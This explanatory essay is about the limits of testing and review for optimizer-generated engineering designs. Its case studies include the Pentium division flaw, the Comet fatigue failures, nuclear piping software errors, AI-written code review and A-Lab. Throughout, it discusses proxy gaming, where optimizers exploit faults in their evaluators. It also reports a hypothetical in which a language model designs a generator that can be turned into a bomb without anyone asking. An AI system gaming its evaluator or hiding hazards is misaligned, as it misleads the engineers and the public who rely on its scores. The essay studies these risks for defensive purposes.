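A decade later, Waymo's robotaxis have driven almost that far, but with paying passengers. They had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026, according to company figures reported in Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026). That is still too few for Waymo to report fatal crashes separately.

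Waymo also pools miles and crashes across software and hardware versions, because splitting them up would leave too few miles for each. That is reasonable for judging the service as a whole, but a fault introduced in the latest version could go unnoticed among millions of miles driven by earlier ones. The fleet added about 50 million miles in the three months to June. At that pace, a new version would need about 16 months to cover 275 million miles, even if every car switched to it on the same day.

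### Leaded gasoline

The longest delays can come from harm unrelated to whether the product works. Leaded gasoline made engines run more smoothly, as its makers wanted. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* argues that a test would have had to run for decades on a huge scale to expose the damage, and that the public's use of the fuel became that test.

The rule of three does not help here. Leaded fuel harmed the brains of people who breathed the exhaust, so an assessor who counted only product failures could have tested engines for billions of hours without recording one.

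The essay calls the problems "nonobvious", which is only partly right. Doctors had long known that lead was poisonous, and workers at plants making the additive died of lead poisoning in 1924, a year after the fuel went on sale. Convincing evidence about small doses spread across a whole population took decades to arrive. The United States did not finish banning the fuel for road vehicles until 1996. Some of that delay came from how slowly the harm appeared, and some came from people who saw a warning and kept selling.

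No optimizer was involved, but one that scored additives on engine knock and price could easily choose a similar substance. To catch it, someone would have to ask where the substance goes after it leaves the engine and who is exposed to it. They could then test it for toxicity without waiting for the fuel to harm the public.

### Accelerated life testing

Engineers don't have to wait 20 years to learn whether a part lasts 20 years. In *accelerated life testing*, they run the product hotter, wetter, faster or under heavier loads than customers will, then use a model to convert test time into service time. For failures driven by heat, the usual model is the Arrhenius equation:

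acceleration = exp[(*E*/*k*) × (1/*T*use − 1/*T*test)]

The temperatures are in kelvin, *k* is Boltzmann's constant, and *E*, the *activation energy*, measures how strongly heat speeds up the failure. If *E* is 0.7 electronvolts, 1,000 hours at 125°C are equivalent to about 78,000 hours at 55°C, or nearly nine years. If *E* is 0.5, the same test represents only about two and a half years. The test hardware runs the same way in both cases, so a clean result doesn't show which conversion is right. A team that takes *E* from an older product assumes that the optimized one fails by the same mechanism.

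Fatigue is easier to speed up. A machine that pulls on a strut 20 times a second completes ten million cycles in six days, whereas a strut that takes one load a minute in service would need 19 years. But the faster test leaves corrosion almost no time to act between loads, so it can miss cracks that need both loading and corrosion. More generally, accelerated testing brings forward only the failures that the added stress affects, so testers must already have thought of the mechanism and chosen a stress that drives it.

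The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, shows how badly the conversion can go wrong. During testing, a section of its cabin survived more than 16,000 cycles of pressure. Airlines began carrying passengers in May 1952. In January 1954 a Comet broke up in the air after about 1,300 pressurized flights, and another followed in April after about 900. Investigators found fatigue in the cabin and concluded that the test section had lasted so long because engineers had earlier loaded it far beyond normal pressure. The overload had stretched the metal slightly at its most stressed points, making it more resistant to fatigue than the metal in the airlines' aircraft.

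The Comet's designers didn't use an optimizer, but the same mistake could mislead someone checking an optimized part. The specimen in a life test should have the same history as the parts customers receive, including material, manufacturing process and earlier loads.

### Monitoring and staged release

Monitoring in service shortens the time between a failure starting and someone recognizing it, and it works well when damage gives a warning. Suppose a crack becomes detectable after 6,000 flights and breaks the part after 10,000. An inspection every 2,000 flights then gives at least two chances to find it. If an optimizer has thinned the part so that it breaks only 1,500 flights after a crack becomes detectable, the old schedule can miss the crack entirely.

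Monitoring can't reveal a failure before it starts, and the data can be slow to arrive even when everything is recorded. In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund, published an independent study of Waymo. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026). The study covered miles driven from 2021 to 2024, so even the newest data were over a year and a half old at publication. The institute's president, David Harkey, said that current data collection isn't good enough to continuously monitor a large expansion (Infobae, *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes*, 2026).

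In a *staged release*, the manufacturer sells a small number of units and waits before selling more. This limits the damage a flaw can do, but it reveals a slow flaw only if the stage lasts long enough. A three-month trial can't expose a fault that takes 18 months to show, however many customers take part.

A small trial can also miss a flaw that affects only some units. If one unit in 1,000 has the flaw, a trial of 200 units has an 18% chance of including at least one of them. By the rule of three, the manufacturer would need about 3,000 units for a 95% chance, and would have to keep them in service long enough for the flaw to appear.

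The manufacturer can shorten the wait by running some units for many more hours a day than customers do. If customers run a machine for four hours a day and the manufacturer runs a few for 20, a flaw that depends on hours of use will show after 3.6 months instead of 18. At 2,000 units a month, 7,200 units will be in service by then instead of 36,000. Rust, however, depends more on the calendar than on hours of use, so the test units would show it no sooner than customers' units.

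## Limiting the damage one bad design can do

The damage from a missed flaw depends on how many units share it. Suppose a manufacturer sells 100,000 pumps, and each has an independent 1% chance of failing, for example because of a bad casting. About 1,000 pumps will fail, give or take about 30. Now suppose the castings are fine, but there is a 1% chance that the design contains a flaw that makes every pump fail. The expected number of failures is still 1,000, but either no pumps will fail or all 100,000 will.

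The manufacturer can plan for independent failures, because 1,100 spare pumps will almost certainly be enough. With the shared flaw, those spares will probably never be needed, but if they are, they will replace only about one pump in 90.

Most products lie somewhere in between. If *n* units each fail with probability *p*, and the failures of any two have a correlation of ρ, then the standard deviation of the number of failures is

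√(*n* × *p* × (1 − *p*) × [1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ])

For the pumps, this gives 31 when ρ is 0 and about 9,950 when ρ is 1. A correlation of 0.01 raises it to about 995, so a small shared weakness can matter more than all the bad castings.

Engineers call it a *common-cause failure* when one underlying error makes many copies fail at once. Proxy gaming produces errors of this kind because the flaw is in the design, and the factory reproduces it in every unit. Testers therefore don't need a large sample, since any test that can reveal the flaw will do so on the first prototype. But if testing misses the flaw, every unit shipped will have it, so an assessor should count the harm from a failure across all the units likely to be in use before anyone finds the flaw.

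### The Pentium division flaw

In 1994, customers discovered an error of this kind in the Pentium, Intel's newest processor. One mistake in a table had reached almost every chip, though no AI optimizer was involved.

The Pentium calculated the answer to a division one base-four digit at a time, using a lookup table with 2,048 cells to choose each digit. A digit slightly too large or too small did no harm, because later digits could compensate. But if the table gave 0 where it should have given 2, later digits couldn't correct the error. Cells that no calculation was supposed to reach held 0.

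*Intel's $475 million error* (2024) reconstructs the table from the chip's transistors, viewed under a microscope. It finds that Intel put one edge of the unused region in the wrong place, so 16 cells that needed a 2 held a 0. Five of those cells could cause wrong answers. Intel said a script had dropped the entries while transferring the table to the chip, but the pattern of missing cells fits a mathematical mistake better.

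The Pentium's flaw affected only about one random division in nine billion. Intel's own testers had found it by the middle of 1994, but the company didn't announce it. In *Pentium FDIV flaw*, the mathematician Thomas Nicely (2011) describes finding it independently. He was adding up the reciprocals of certain prime numbers on several computers, and in October his Pentium gave a different result from an older Intel 486. He traced the discrepancy to a single division, 1/824,633,702,441. He then repeated the division in other software and on other Pentium machines, and checked that a 486 with the same type of internal connections got it right, which left the processor as the only possible cause. When Intel's support staff had no explanation after six days, he emailed people who were likely to have access to other Pentiums. The story reached the press about a week later.

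In a December 1994 trade analysis, *How Bad Is the Pentium FPU Bug?*, Gwennap estimated that Intel had shipped four to five million flawed chips. He estimated that a full recall would cost more than $1 billion, but that Intel's existing program, which offered new chips mainly to customers who did heavy calculations, would cost less than $10 million. After weeks of bad publicity, Intel agreed to replace any flawed chip and took a charge of $475 million.

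Intel and IBM disagreed about how often users would get a wrong answer. Intel estimated once in 27,000 years for a typical spreadsheet user. IBM Research (1994) estimated once every 24 days, partly because the numbers in real calculations aren't random. For example, a computer that subtracts 1.1 from 4.1 may store a number very slightly below 3, the kind most likely to trigger the flaw. Gwennap accepted that such numbers were riskier but thought IBM had greatly exaggerated how many different divisions people do, and he noted that IBM sold competing processors. Edelman (1997), who worked through the mathematics of the flaw, thought evaluating the risk to users might be infeasible.

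Even Intel's figure looks less reassuring when applied to all the chips. If four to five million people each got one wrong answer every 27,000 years, together they would get about 150 to 185 wrong answers a year.

The harm seems to have stayed financial mainly because the errors were rare and usually small, most often affecting the ninth or tenth decimal digit. Wolfram Research, which makes Mathematica, wrote in *A Discussion of and Fix for the Pentium FDIV Bug* (2018) that no user had reported encountering the flaw in actual work. Nicely's workplace kept two flawed machines in public use for five years and offered a reward, which nobody claimed, for any error that hadn't been contrived.

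Luck may also have helped, because the chip wasn't restricted to harmless work. Gwennap calculated that an engineer running simulations all day might get a wrong result every three months, with no warning, and that the worst outcome could be an incorrectly designed part. When Nicely passed his test program to a nuclear engineering firm, the firm found the flaw in all its new Pentium machines. He doesn't report any effect on the firm's work.

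### How harm spreads beyond one product

The Pentium's error spread by *replication*, since every chip had the same table. It could also have spread through *dependence*, when people use one product to build or run another. A wrong division in a structural calculation could have ended up in the dimensions of a bridge, and replacing the chip wouldn't have corrected the bridge. Gwennap advised mathematicians to treat all their earlier Pentium calculations as suspect. The assessor of an optimized part needs to know what relies on it, because the failure of a cheap valve can shut down an expensive plant.

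An error can also spread through a shared design tool, even among products that look nothing alike. In March 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered five power reactors to shut down within 48 hours. The NRC's *Stress Analysis of Safety-Related Piping* (1979) explains that an engineering firm had analyzed some of the reactors' pipes with a computer program that might understate the stresses.

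The program calculated the loads from an earthquake's horizontal and vertical shaking separately, then added them with their plus and minus signs. Loads of +10 and −8 would add up to only 2, although the two could reinforce each other in a real earthquake. The NRC identifies the firm as Stone & Webster. According to NRC correspondence, the problem was found during a review of a stress analysis for an overweight valve, and the commission was troubled by how long it had taken to find. The NRC's *Seismic Stress Analysis of Safety-Related Piping* (1979) says a second, accepted program gave significantly different results.

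The commission then told every reactor operator and permit holder to look for piping analyzed in the same way. *Closeout of IE Bulletin 79-07* records that they had to re-evaluate it and estimate how well the plant could withstand an earthquake in the meantime. There was no specific official guidance on combining these loads when regulators first reviewed the plants, and the NRC said in answers to later questions that industry practice varied. That variety may have kept the error out of some other plants.

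A tool's supplier may not know which products an error puts at risk. In the 1990s Boeing Computer Services reported errors in two structural analysis programs, ANSYS and GTSTRUDL, that it had supplied to nuclear firms. It didn't know what its customers had used the programs for, so it had to leave the firms to judge whether the errors affected safety (NRC, *Information Notice No. 96-29*, 1996).

These firms got into trouble without optimizers, but optimizers would make a shared tool riskier. Suppose a surrogate model badly overrates one design in a thousand. If 20 firms each use it to check one hand-drawn design, there is about a 2% chance that at least one firm will have a faulty design. If each firm instead searches 10,000 designs and picks the one with the best score, nearly all the firms could end up with a faulty design. Their products could then fail for the same reason, even if they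 look different and come from competing companies.

### When the product works as intended

*Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* describes a garage fusion generator that would pass any test of whether it works. In Wentworth's story, a future language model designs the generator to be cheap and simple. Nobody asks the model whether the generator could easily be turned into a bomb, though its answer would have been yes. The owner shares the plans online, and once enough people have them, somebody works out that the generator can be made into a bomb.

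This is better described as an incomplete specification than as proxy gaming, because the request left out the requirement that the generator not work well as a bomb. One way to tell the two problems apart is to imagine measuring the requested property perfectly. The estate car with almost no ground clearance would lose its excellent drag score, but the generator would keep its score because it really does produce cheap power.

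The boundary isn't always clear. Flynn's genetic circuits scored well on a simulator that ignored how much they slowed the cell's growth. Similarly, if the features that make a generator cheap also make it easier to weaponize, a search for low cost will favor more dangerous designs. That fits a broad definition of proxy gaming, since the score rises at the expense of something people want. Wentworth doesn't say whether the generator's low cost and its danger are connected.

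The distinction matters because the argument for testing before use depends on a gamed design performing poorly when somebody measures it properly. Engineers could measure the output of a generator with an unstated danger using better instruments, hide the tests from the optimizer and run the generator for 20 years, and every result would be good. To find the danger, they need someone to ask how the product could hurt someone or be misused, for instance in a hazard review by people from outside the project.

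A defender of the argument can reply that the generator is not a counterexample because the claim was only about proxy gaming. That seems right, but the defender then has to give up the broader conclusion that testing makes an optimizer's designs safe to use. The defender could also fairly say that a human inventor might have overlooked the bomb too, though people may have less experience to draw on when a search produces an unfamiliar kind of design.

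Wentworth doubts that people could solve the problem by asking an AI what they have overlooked. He imagines a medieval lord who hears that a strange powder will explode. The lord knows too little chemistry to check the claim by reasoning, and he could test it only by mixing explosives in his backyard. A reviewer may likewise be unable to tell a correct warning from a wrong one.

### How an optimizer uses up a safety factor

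A *safety factor* is the ratio between the load a part can bear and the load people expect it to bear. If a bracket is expected to carry 10 kilonewtons and the safety factor is 1.5, its predicted strength must be at least 15 kilonewtons. An optimizer set to minimize weight will remove metal until the prediction is almost exactly 15, because any further strength adds weight without improving the design's score.

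The result is worse if the safety factor is only a preference. Suppose each kilonewton of missing strength lowers the score by 100 points, but the metal this saves raises it by 150. The optimizer will then remove the entire safety margin.

Even a strict limit can give less protection when an optimizer makes the design instead of a person. A bracket designed by hand may have one place where the predicted strength is 15 and many others where it is 20 or more, because the designer chose standard thicknesses. An optimizer trims the other places too, so there are more places where an error can cause a failure. It also tends to find places where the evaluator overestimates the strength.

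Suppose the bracket has 40 places where it could break, and the real strength of each varies independently around its mean with a standard deviation of 1.5 kilonewtons. The bracket fails if any one place can't bear 10 kilonewtons.

| Bracket | Places predicted at 15 kN | Mean real strength there | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designed by hand | 1 | 15 kN | 0.04% |
| Optimized, accurate evaluator | 40 | 15 kN | 1.7% |
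| Optimized, evaluator 10% too high | 40 | 13.5 kN | 33% |

All three brackets have a safety factor of 1.5 on paper, but engineers would have to raise the third bracket's to about 1.8 to bring its risk back down to 0.04%. The increase in risk would be smaller if all 40 places were strong or weak together, for example because they came from the same batch of metal. But a safety factor that worked for hand-designed parts may have depended partly on extra strength that nobody planned.

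Engineers should therefore make the safety factor a strict limit, recalculate it for the finished design with an independent method, and set it according to the errors they have found in winning designs. They should also protect features whose value the evaluator doesn't measure, such as a second bolt that holds if the first one breaks. Otherwise the optimizer will treat the second bolt as unnecessary weight.

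Extra margin doesn't always require extra resources. When Intel repaired the Pentium's table, it put a 2 in every unused cell instead of correcting only the faulty ones. This removed the misplaced edge, and the new table needed about a third fewer rows of circuitry.

### Other ways to limit the damage

A safety factor makes failure less likely, while other measures limit how many units fail or how much harm each failure does. The table uses the earlier example of 100,000 pumps with a 1% chance of a flaw that makes all of them fail.

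| Measure | Average number of failures | Chance that all 100,000 fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Two unrelated designs, used for half the pumps each | 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| A first stage of 1,000 pumps that reveals the flaw nine times in ten | 109 | 1 in 1,000 |
| A recall that repairs 80% of the pumps in time | 200 | None, but 20,000 may fail |

*Diversity of designs* is useful when losing half the pumps is bearable but losing all of them is not. It doesn't reduce the average damage, and it nearly doubles the chance that at least one design is faulty. It also assumes that the two designs don't share an error, so two optimizers that use the same surrogate model may provide very little diversity. Similarly, Nicely recommended repeating any calculation that could affect people's lives, preferably on a different processor with different software. He later encountered more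 than 50 other machine errors, and in several cases his only clue was that a second machine gave a different answer.

*Staged release* assumes that the first customers will encounter the flaw and report it before the manufacturer sells many more. Most of the remaining risk comes from the one time in ten when they don't. The Pentium's flaw caused errors so rarely that a small first stage would probably not have revealed it. Nicely says that none of roughly a million users had noticed it after more than a year of sales. The first customers also need to resemble later ones, because a pump that works well for 1,000 farms may fail in a chemical plant.

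*Recall* works only if a safe replacement exists and the manufacturer can reach the owners in time. Intel found its flaw around June 1994 but didn't expect to ship corrected chips in volume until the following January. With design software, even finding the users can be hard. When Boeing sent error notices for the two structural analysis programs, its nuclear administrator, R. S. Orr, told the NRC that four former customers hadn't received them because Boeing didn't have their current addresses. A later letter from Mark Snyder, about errors reported in 2003, lists eight such customers, including Stone & Webster.

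Manufacturers can make recalls easier by designing products that can be repaired in place. The Pentium's built-in instructions were fixed in the silicon, but its successor, the Pentium Pro, could load a limited number of corrections each time the computer started. No manufacturer could recall the fusion generator, because anyone with a copy of the plans could build another.

*Physical containment* keeps the failure away from people if the product fails. A strong casing can catch a broken turbine blade, and a relief valve can release pressure before a tank bursts. This assumes engineers know how violent the failure could be. If they size the casing with the same simulation that misjudged the blade, the casing may also be too weak. They should keep the casing and the valve outside the optimizer's control, since both add weight without improving normal performance.

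A manufacturer can also limit what customers use a product for. Some early Intel 386 processors sometimes got 32-bit multiplications wrong because their layout left too little electrical margin. Intel sold those chips with a label saying they were for 16-bit software only. The label could protect only customers who read and followed it, whereas a casing works even if nobody knows it is there.

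## Matching the number of candidates to the engineers who review them

An optimizer can propose thousands of designs in the time an engineer takes to examine one properly. Engineers therefore review only some of the designs, usually those with the best scores, which are also the most likely to have scored well because of an error in the evaluator. A longer search gives engineers more designs to review and makes the ones they select worse.

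### Why exploits collect at the top of a ranking

Suppose an optimizer produces 10,000 candidates, and 1% of them exploit a fault in the evaluator. Without the fault, all the scores would follow a standard normal distribution. The fault adds 3 to the scores of the 100 gamed designs. About 13 of the 9,900 honest designs (one in 740) and 50 of the 100 gamed designs then score above 3, so about 79% of the designs above 3 are gamed.

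This is the optimizer's curse again, applied to a shortlist instead of a single winner. It gets worse as the search grows, because reviewers can't lengthen the shortlist to match. The table shows what happens if they always examine the top 20, assuming that a review exposes 90% of gamed designs and passes all the others.

| Candidates searched | Gamed share of the top 20 | Gamed share of the designs that pass review |
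|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 39% | 6% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 78% |

The reviewers are equally skilled and careful in every row. Their approval is strong evidence that a design isn't gamed when there are 100 candidates, but when there are 10,000, most of the designs they approve are gamed. Asking the optimizer for a shorter list doesn't help, because the top ten of 10,000 would be almost entirely exploits.

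A shortlist full of exploits can still be useful. An engineer who picked designs at random would have to examine about 300 to have a 95% chance of seeing one exploit, whereas the top-ranked design is almost certain to be one. If the exploits all share a recognizable fault, reviewers may understand it after two or three designs and then repair the evaluator or write an automatic check that removes the rest. The estate cars in ShapeBench all scraped the road, so anyone who had seen one do it knew what was wrong with the others.

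But if every exploit has a different cause, each one takes a full review to diagnose. In the example, about 20 exploits rank above the best honest design, and reviewers have to work through more than 45 exploits to find ten honest designs. At six hours per review, that is about 280 hours.

A quick independent check before the ranking saves much of this time. If the check removes 90% of the gamed designs and none of the others, the share of gamed designs among those scoring above 3 falls from 79% to 27%.

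### How much of the output reviewers can examine

The share of candidates that reviewers can examine properly is

(reviewers × weekly review hours each) / (candidates per week × hours per review)

up to a maximum of 1. Suppose four engineers can each spend 15 hours a week on reviews, a proper review takes six hours, and the optimizer delivers 200 candidates a week. The engineers have 60 hours for 1,200 hours of work. They can examine ten candidates, or 5%, and the other 190 go unexamined. Examining everything would take 80 engineers.

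If the company builds only examined designs, the shortage just means that it misses some good ones. The risk of building unexamined designs arises when a deadline or sales target depends on using more than ten designs a week.

The engineers could instead spread their 60 hours over all 200 candidates, at 18 minutes each. This might catch more gamed designs than properly reviewing ten chosen at random, which would catch 4.5% of them on average if each review had a 90% chance of exposing an exploit. The quick reviews would catch the estate cars but miss the airfoils unless someone ran XFOIL. They would also hide the shortage of review time, because every design would have an engineer's approval and the records would no longer show which ones anyone had examined properly.

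The hours per review are the hardest number to obtain, because a manager can always make them smaller on paper. One way to measure them is to add designs with known faults to the queue and count how many the reviewers catch at different speeds. This also estimates *d*, the chance that a review exposes a gamed design, under real working conditions.

### When reviewers defer to the machine

Reviewers may also give a high score more weight than it deserves. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated result and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort, or if they had a favourable view of AI. Rejecting a design often takes extra effort too,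 because the reviewer has to explain the decision instead of just signing off.

Agreement between machines can be especially persuasive. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams of people answered questions with help from AI systems. Teams that started with the right answer switched to a wrong one only 1.7% of the time overall, but more than 10% of the time when the AI systems agreed on a wrong answer. A reviewer who learns that four search methods produced the same shape could easily make the same mistake, even though all four used the same evaluator. The teams made the opposite mistake more often, missing 3.9% of their chances to benefit from correct advice, so telling reviewers to distrust the machine can also lead to errors.

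It is uncertain how far these results apply to professional engineers. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers who were paid by the task and had no stake in the answer, or gave experts a task unlike their own work. Evidence of bias was much weaker when experts did a realistic task from their own field, and all four studies that found no bias tested experts on such tasks.

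The little direct evidence on mechanical design is less encouraging. In *Transformer-Based Interfaces for Mechanical Assembly Design* (2025), people built gear trains with a model that suggested the next part. One participant who knew little about gears said he would trust the AI and take its top pick. An experienced gear designer did much the same, and when the model rated all the options equally, he became frustrated and did not use his own judgment. Only a few people used the prototype, so these observations show that experts can defer in this way but not how often they do.

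*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on pathologists, reports that earlier findings conflict on whether time pressure makes people defer more, and that the effect may depend on the task.

A team can measure the effect in its own reviewers with a method from *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024). In that experiment, people estimated the proportion of tumour cells on 20 slides, first alone and then with an AI system's estimate. The researchers counted how often a correct first estimate became wrong after the person saw a wrong prediction. Engineers could likewise record a verdict on each design before they see its score. The first verdict is also useful in itself, because the score could not have influenced it.

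### A software company that doubled its output

The best measurements of reviewers falling behind come from software. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged *pull requests* per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues can examine before someone merges it into the product. By April 2026, pull requests per active developer had risen from 21.2 a month to 44.3, or 2.09 times the level of early 2025. (These averages cover the 564 developers who were active for at least three months.)

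The company's number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the average load per reviewer roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

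The percentages understate the change, because they apply to a much larger total. If the earlier percentages and the total use the same baseline, 11 of every 100 pull requests the company used to produce had no human review. It now produces 310 in the same time, and about 99 have none, which is nine times as many. By the same arithmetic, the number of pull requests with written human comments rose from 39 to about 65, so reviewers weren't doing less work.

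Despite this, the usual signs of quality changed little. Developers still merged most pull requests, though the rate fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that were *reverts*, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. Authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature in the next week or two. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

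That seems right, and it is evidence against assuming that every skipped review lets a fault through. The automated reviews may have caught the same faults, or the human reviews may never have caught many. But a change is reverted only if someone notices a fault, traces it to that change and undoes the change instead of patching it. Reverts therefore don't reflect security holes that nobody has found, or code that works but will be hard to maintain. A flat merge rate is even weaker evidence, because merging depends on the review process, which had just become more lenient.

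Even if the share of pull requests that are reverted stays about the same, tripling the pull requests roughly triples the reverts. This may be acceptable for a company that can undo a change in minutes, but for a manufacturer, three times as many faulty parts in service means three times the harm.

Review practices have changed differently at some other organizations. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organizations and found that people still reviewed about 80% of pull requests written without AI. The rate for AI-written ones was typically about 8 percentage points lower, though the gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor. Comments per thousand lines of code fell for both kinds, so the detail of reviews there seems to have declined more than their frequency. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking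 For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found no recorded review for 61% of pull requests written by AI agents in popular open-source projects, although maintainers may have read some of them without commenting.

The arithmetic carries over best to engineering. If tools speed up design but not review, the share of designs that anyone examines properly will fall, and a company that measures only its output won't notice. The flat revert rate carries over much less well, because software teams can release a change to a few users, watch for errors and undo it the same day, whereas engineers can't do that with a bridge. On the other hand, many engineering firms have to prototype a product and obtain formal approval before they sell it, so a hurried review is less likely to be the last check. The AI tools in these studies were also general language models, which write code that a reviewer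 can at least read, but a reviewer can't see a surrogate's error in the lift of a wing by looking at the drawing.

### Testing every design

If people can't examine every design, they may be able to test every design instead. *Validation and analysis of 12,000 AI-driven CAR-T designs* (Kosonocky, Abel and colleagues, 2026) reports on Bits to Binders, a competition in which 28 teams used AI methods to design 12,000 small proteins. Each protein was meant to recognize CD20, a molecule on the surface of some cancer cells. The organizers built the proteins into the receptors of *CAR-T cells*, immune cells engineered to attack a chosen target.

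The organizers tested all the designs in one pool. Every engineered cell carried the DNA for its own design, which served as a label. The organizers grew the cells for two weeks, some with CD20-bearing cancer cells and some without, and then counted the labels by sequencing the DNA. If a design worked, the cancer cells made its T cells multiply, so its label became more common. The labels of 707 designs (5.9%) at least doubled relative to the control.

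The teams had ranked their own designs by how likely they thought each was to succeed, using folding scores and other measures. No team's ranking had a significant positive correlation with success in the screen, and two had a significant negative one. By testing every design instead of only each team's favourites, the organizers avoided relying on rankings that would have helped little and sometimes done harm.

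But the pooled screen is also a proxy, and designs can rank highly because of its errors. The organizers remade the ten best distinct designs and tested each separately. Seven again multiplied and released immune signals in response to the cancer cells. The other three did no better than ordinary T cells, and two of those had almost no receptor on their surface. Only four of the ten killed CD20-bearing cells selectively at a significant level. Kosonocky and colleagues therefore treat 707 as an upper bound on the number of working designs.

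The shortage of reviewers had also moved to the full set of tests. The screen reduced 12,000 designs to 707, but only ten of those, or 1.4%, were fully tested. For the other 697, the only evidence is about growth, in cells from a single donor.

Pooling works for designs that are tiny, easy to copy and able to carry their own labels. The organizers also started with a laboratory that had already run this kind of screen. Programs and some small printed parts are similarly easy to test in bulk, but large parts such as turbine blades can't be pooled this way. Even a small error rate matters in a mass test, because a screen that wrongly passed 1% of 12,000 useless designs would produce 120 false successes.

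### Automating the judgment

Another way to keep up is to let software decide whether each design has succeeded. A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, did this for new materials. Its robots mix and heat powders to make compounds that are predicted to be stable, based on a database of calculations.

To find out what the robots have made, A-Lab measures how the powder scatters X-rays, which produces a pattern of peaks that depends on the arrangement of the atoms. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) explain in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* that two machine-learning models identify the compounds from this pattern. Automated *Rietveld refinement* then checks the answer by adjusting a model of the crystal until its calculated pattern fits the measured one. The system records a success if the target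 makes up more than half of the product, and otherwise tries another recipe.

In November 2023 the team reported that A-Lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 attempted, in 17 days. Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, soon objected to the analysis, according to Chemistry World (2024). Leeman, Liu and colleagues, including Palgrave, then checked the results by hand in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024). They found at least one error in the results for 35 of the 36 compounds that the A-Lab paper classed as full successes.

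| Error | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The fitted model matched the measured pattern very poorly | 18 |
| The fit used a different structure from the predicted one | 8 |
| Nothing showed that the atoms had the predicted order, and a disordered version was already known | 24 |
| The compound was correctly identified but already known | 3 |

The most common error concerns *disorder*. Two metals in a crystal can occupy separate positions in a regular arrangement or share the same positions at random. The database contained only ordered structures, because its calculations can't represent shared positions. It therefore listed as new many compounds that chemists already knew in a disordered form. The X-ray patterns of the two forms can be nearly identical, and A-Lab's reference patterns for its targets came from the same database, so the check relied on the same assumption of order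 as the prediction.

Leeman and colleagues concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials and that automated Rietveld analysis was "not yet reliable". Gerbrand Ceder, one of A-Lab's leaders, had already responded to Palgrave's first criticisms in December 2023. He agreed that a person could analyze the samples better, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

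Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues published a formal correction, *Author Correction*, in January 2026. They report that they re-analyzed the patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of 40 successes, with the other four inconclusive. They dropped one more compound because it had been in the training data by mistake. They also write that they had meant the materials were new to the platform, "not necessarily new to science".

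The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they were answering different questions. The critics asked whether A-Lab had made anything new, and the corrected paper no longer claims that it had. The corrected paper reports whether A-Lab made its targets, and it counts a partly disordered version as a success. By that standard the software was right about nine times in ten, although this figure comes from the team's own re-analysis, which outside reviewers checked. The software might be good enough for someone who needs only the right mixture of elements in roughly the right structure, but not for someone whose product depends on the exact order of the atoms.

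The A-Lab case is evidence about what happens to errors when software both produces results and judges them. The robots needed 17 days to make the samples, and the published record took more than two years to correct. The case is weaker evidence of proxy gaming and doesn't prove it. A-Lab could have kept changing recipes until the analysis wrongly accepted one, but 30 of the 36 successes came from its initial recipes, which it based on published work.

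Automated judgment is safer when it only decides what to test next. Garcia, Dixit and Rocklin (2026), in *Evaluating zero‐shot prediction of monomeric protein design success*, collected 614 designed proteins that laboratories had already tested and checked whether AlphaFold and similar networks could distinguish the successes from the failures. The networks' confidence scores ranked a success above a failure between 60% and 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Combining the scores did not improve the ranking significantly.

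Keeping the half of the designs with the best scores raised the success rate from 39% to 57%. That saves a good deal of laboratory work, but 43% of the selected designs still failed, and the filter discarded roughly a quarter of the good ones. The test also favoured the filter, because nobody had used these networks to create the designs. The filter would help less if a search had already maximized the same scores.

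### Designs that nobody can explain

Four of the seven working designs in Bits to Binders showed no measurable binding to CD20 when the organizers tested it directly. Cells with these designs still responded to the cancer cells, and two of the four killed them selectively. Kosonocky and colleagues suggest that many weak contacts may add up, or that the cells were responding to something other than CD20. The test may also have missed binding because it used each protein on its own, outside the receptor. Requiring evidence of CD20 binding would have excluded four designs that worked, but an engineer who relied only on the growth screen would have approved them without knowing what the cells were responding to.

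Radio engineers have the same difficulty with some machine-designed circuits. Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton University uses a neural network to predict how a pattern of metal on a chip will carry high-frequency signals, then searches for a pattern with the behaviour it wants. The results look like random blotches instead of textbook coils and straight lines, and Sengupta has said that people can't really understand them. The group has built some of these circuits, and they performed well when measured.

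Engineers can largely rely on measuring what a metal pattern like this does, without having to explain how it works. The pattern responds to ordinary signals in direct proportion to their strength, so its behaviour at one frequency doesn't depend on signals at another. If it has four connections, 16 numbers fully describe what it does to signals between them at a given frequency, and an engineer can measure all 16 across the whole range of use. Physics also provides a check that doesn't depend on the neural network. The metal has no power source, so a prediction must be wrong if it shows more power coming out than going in.

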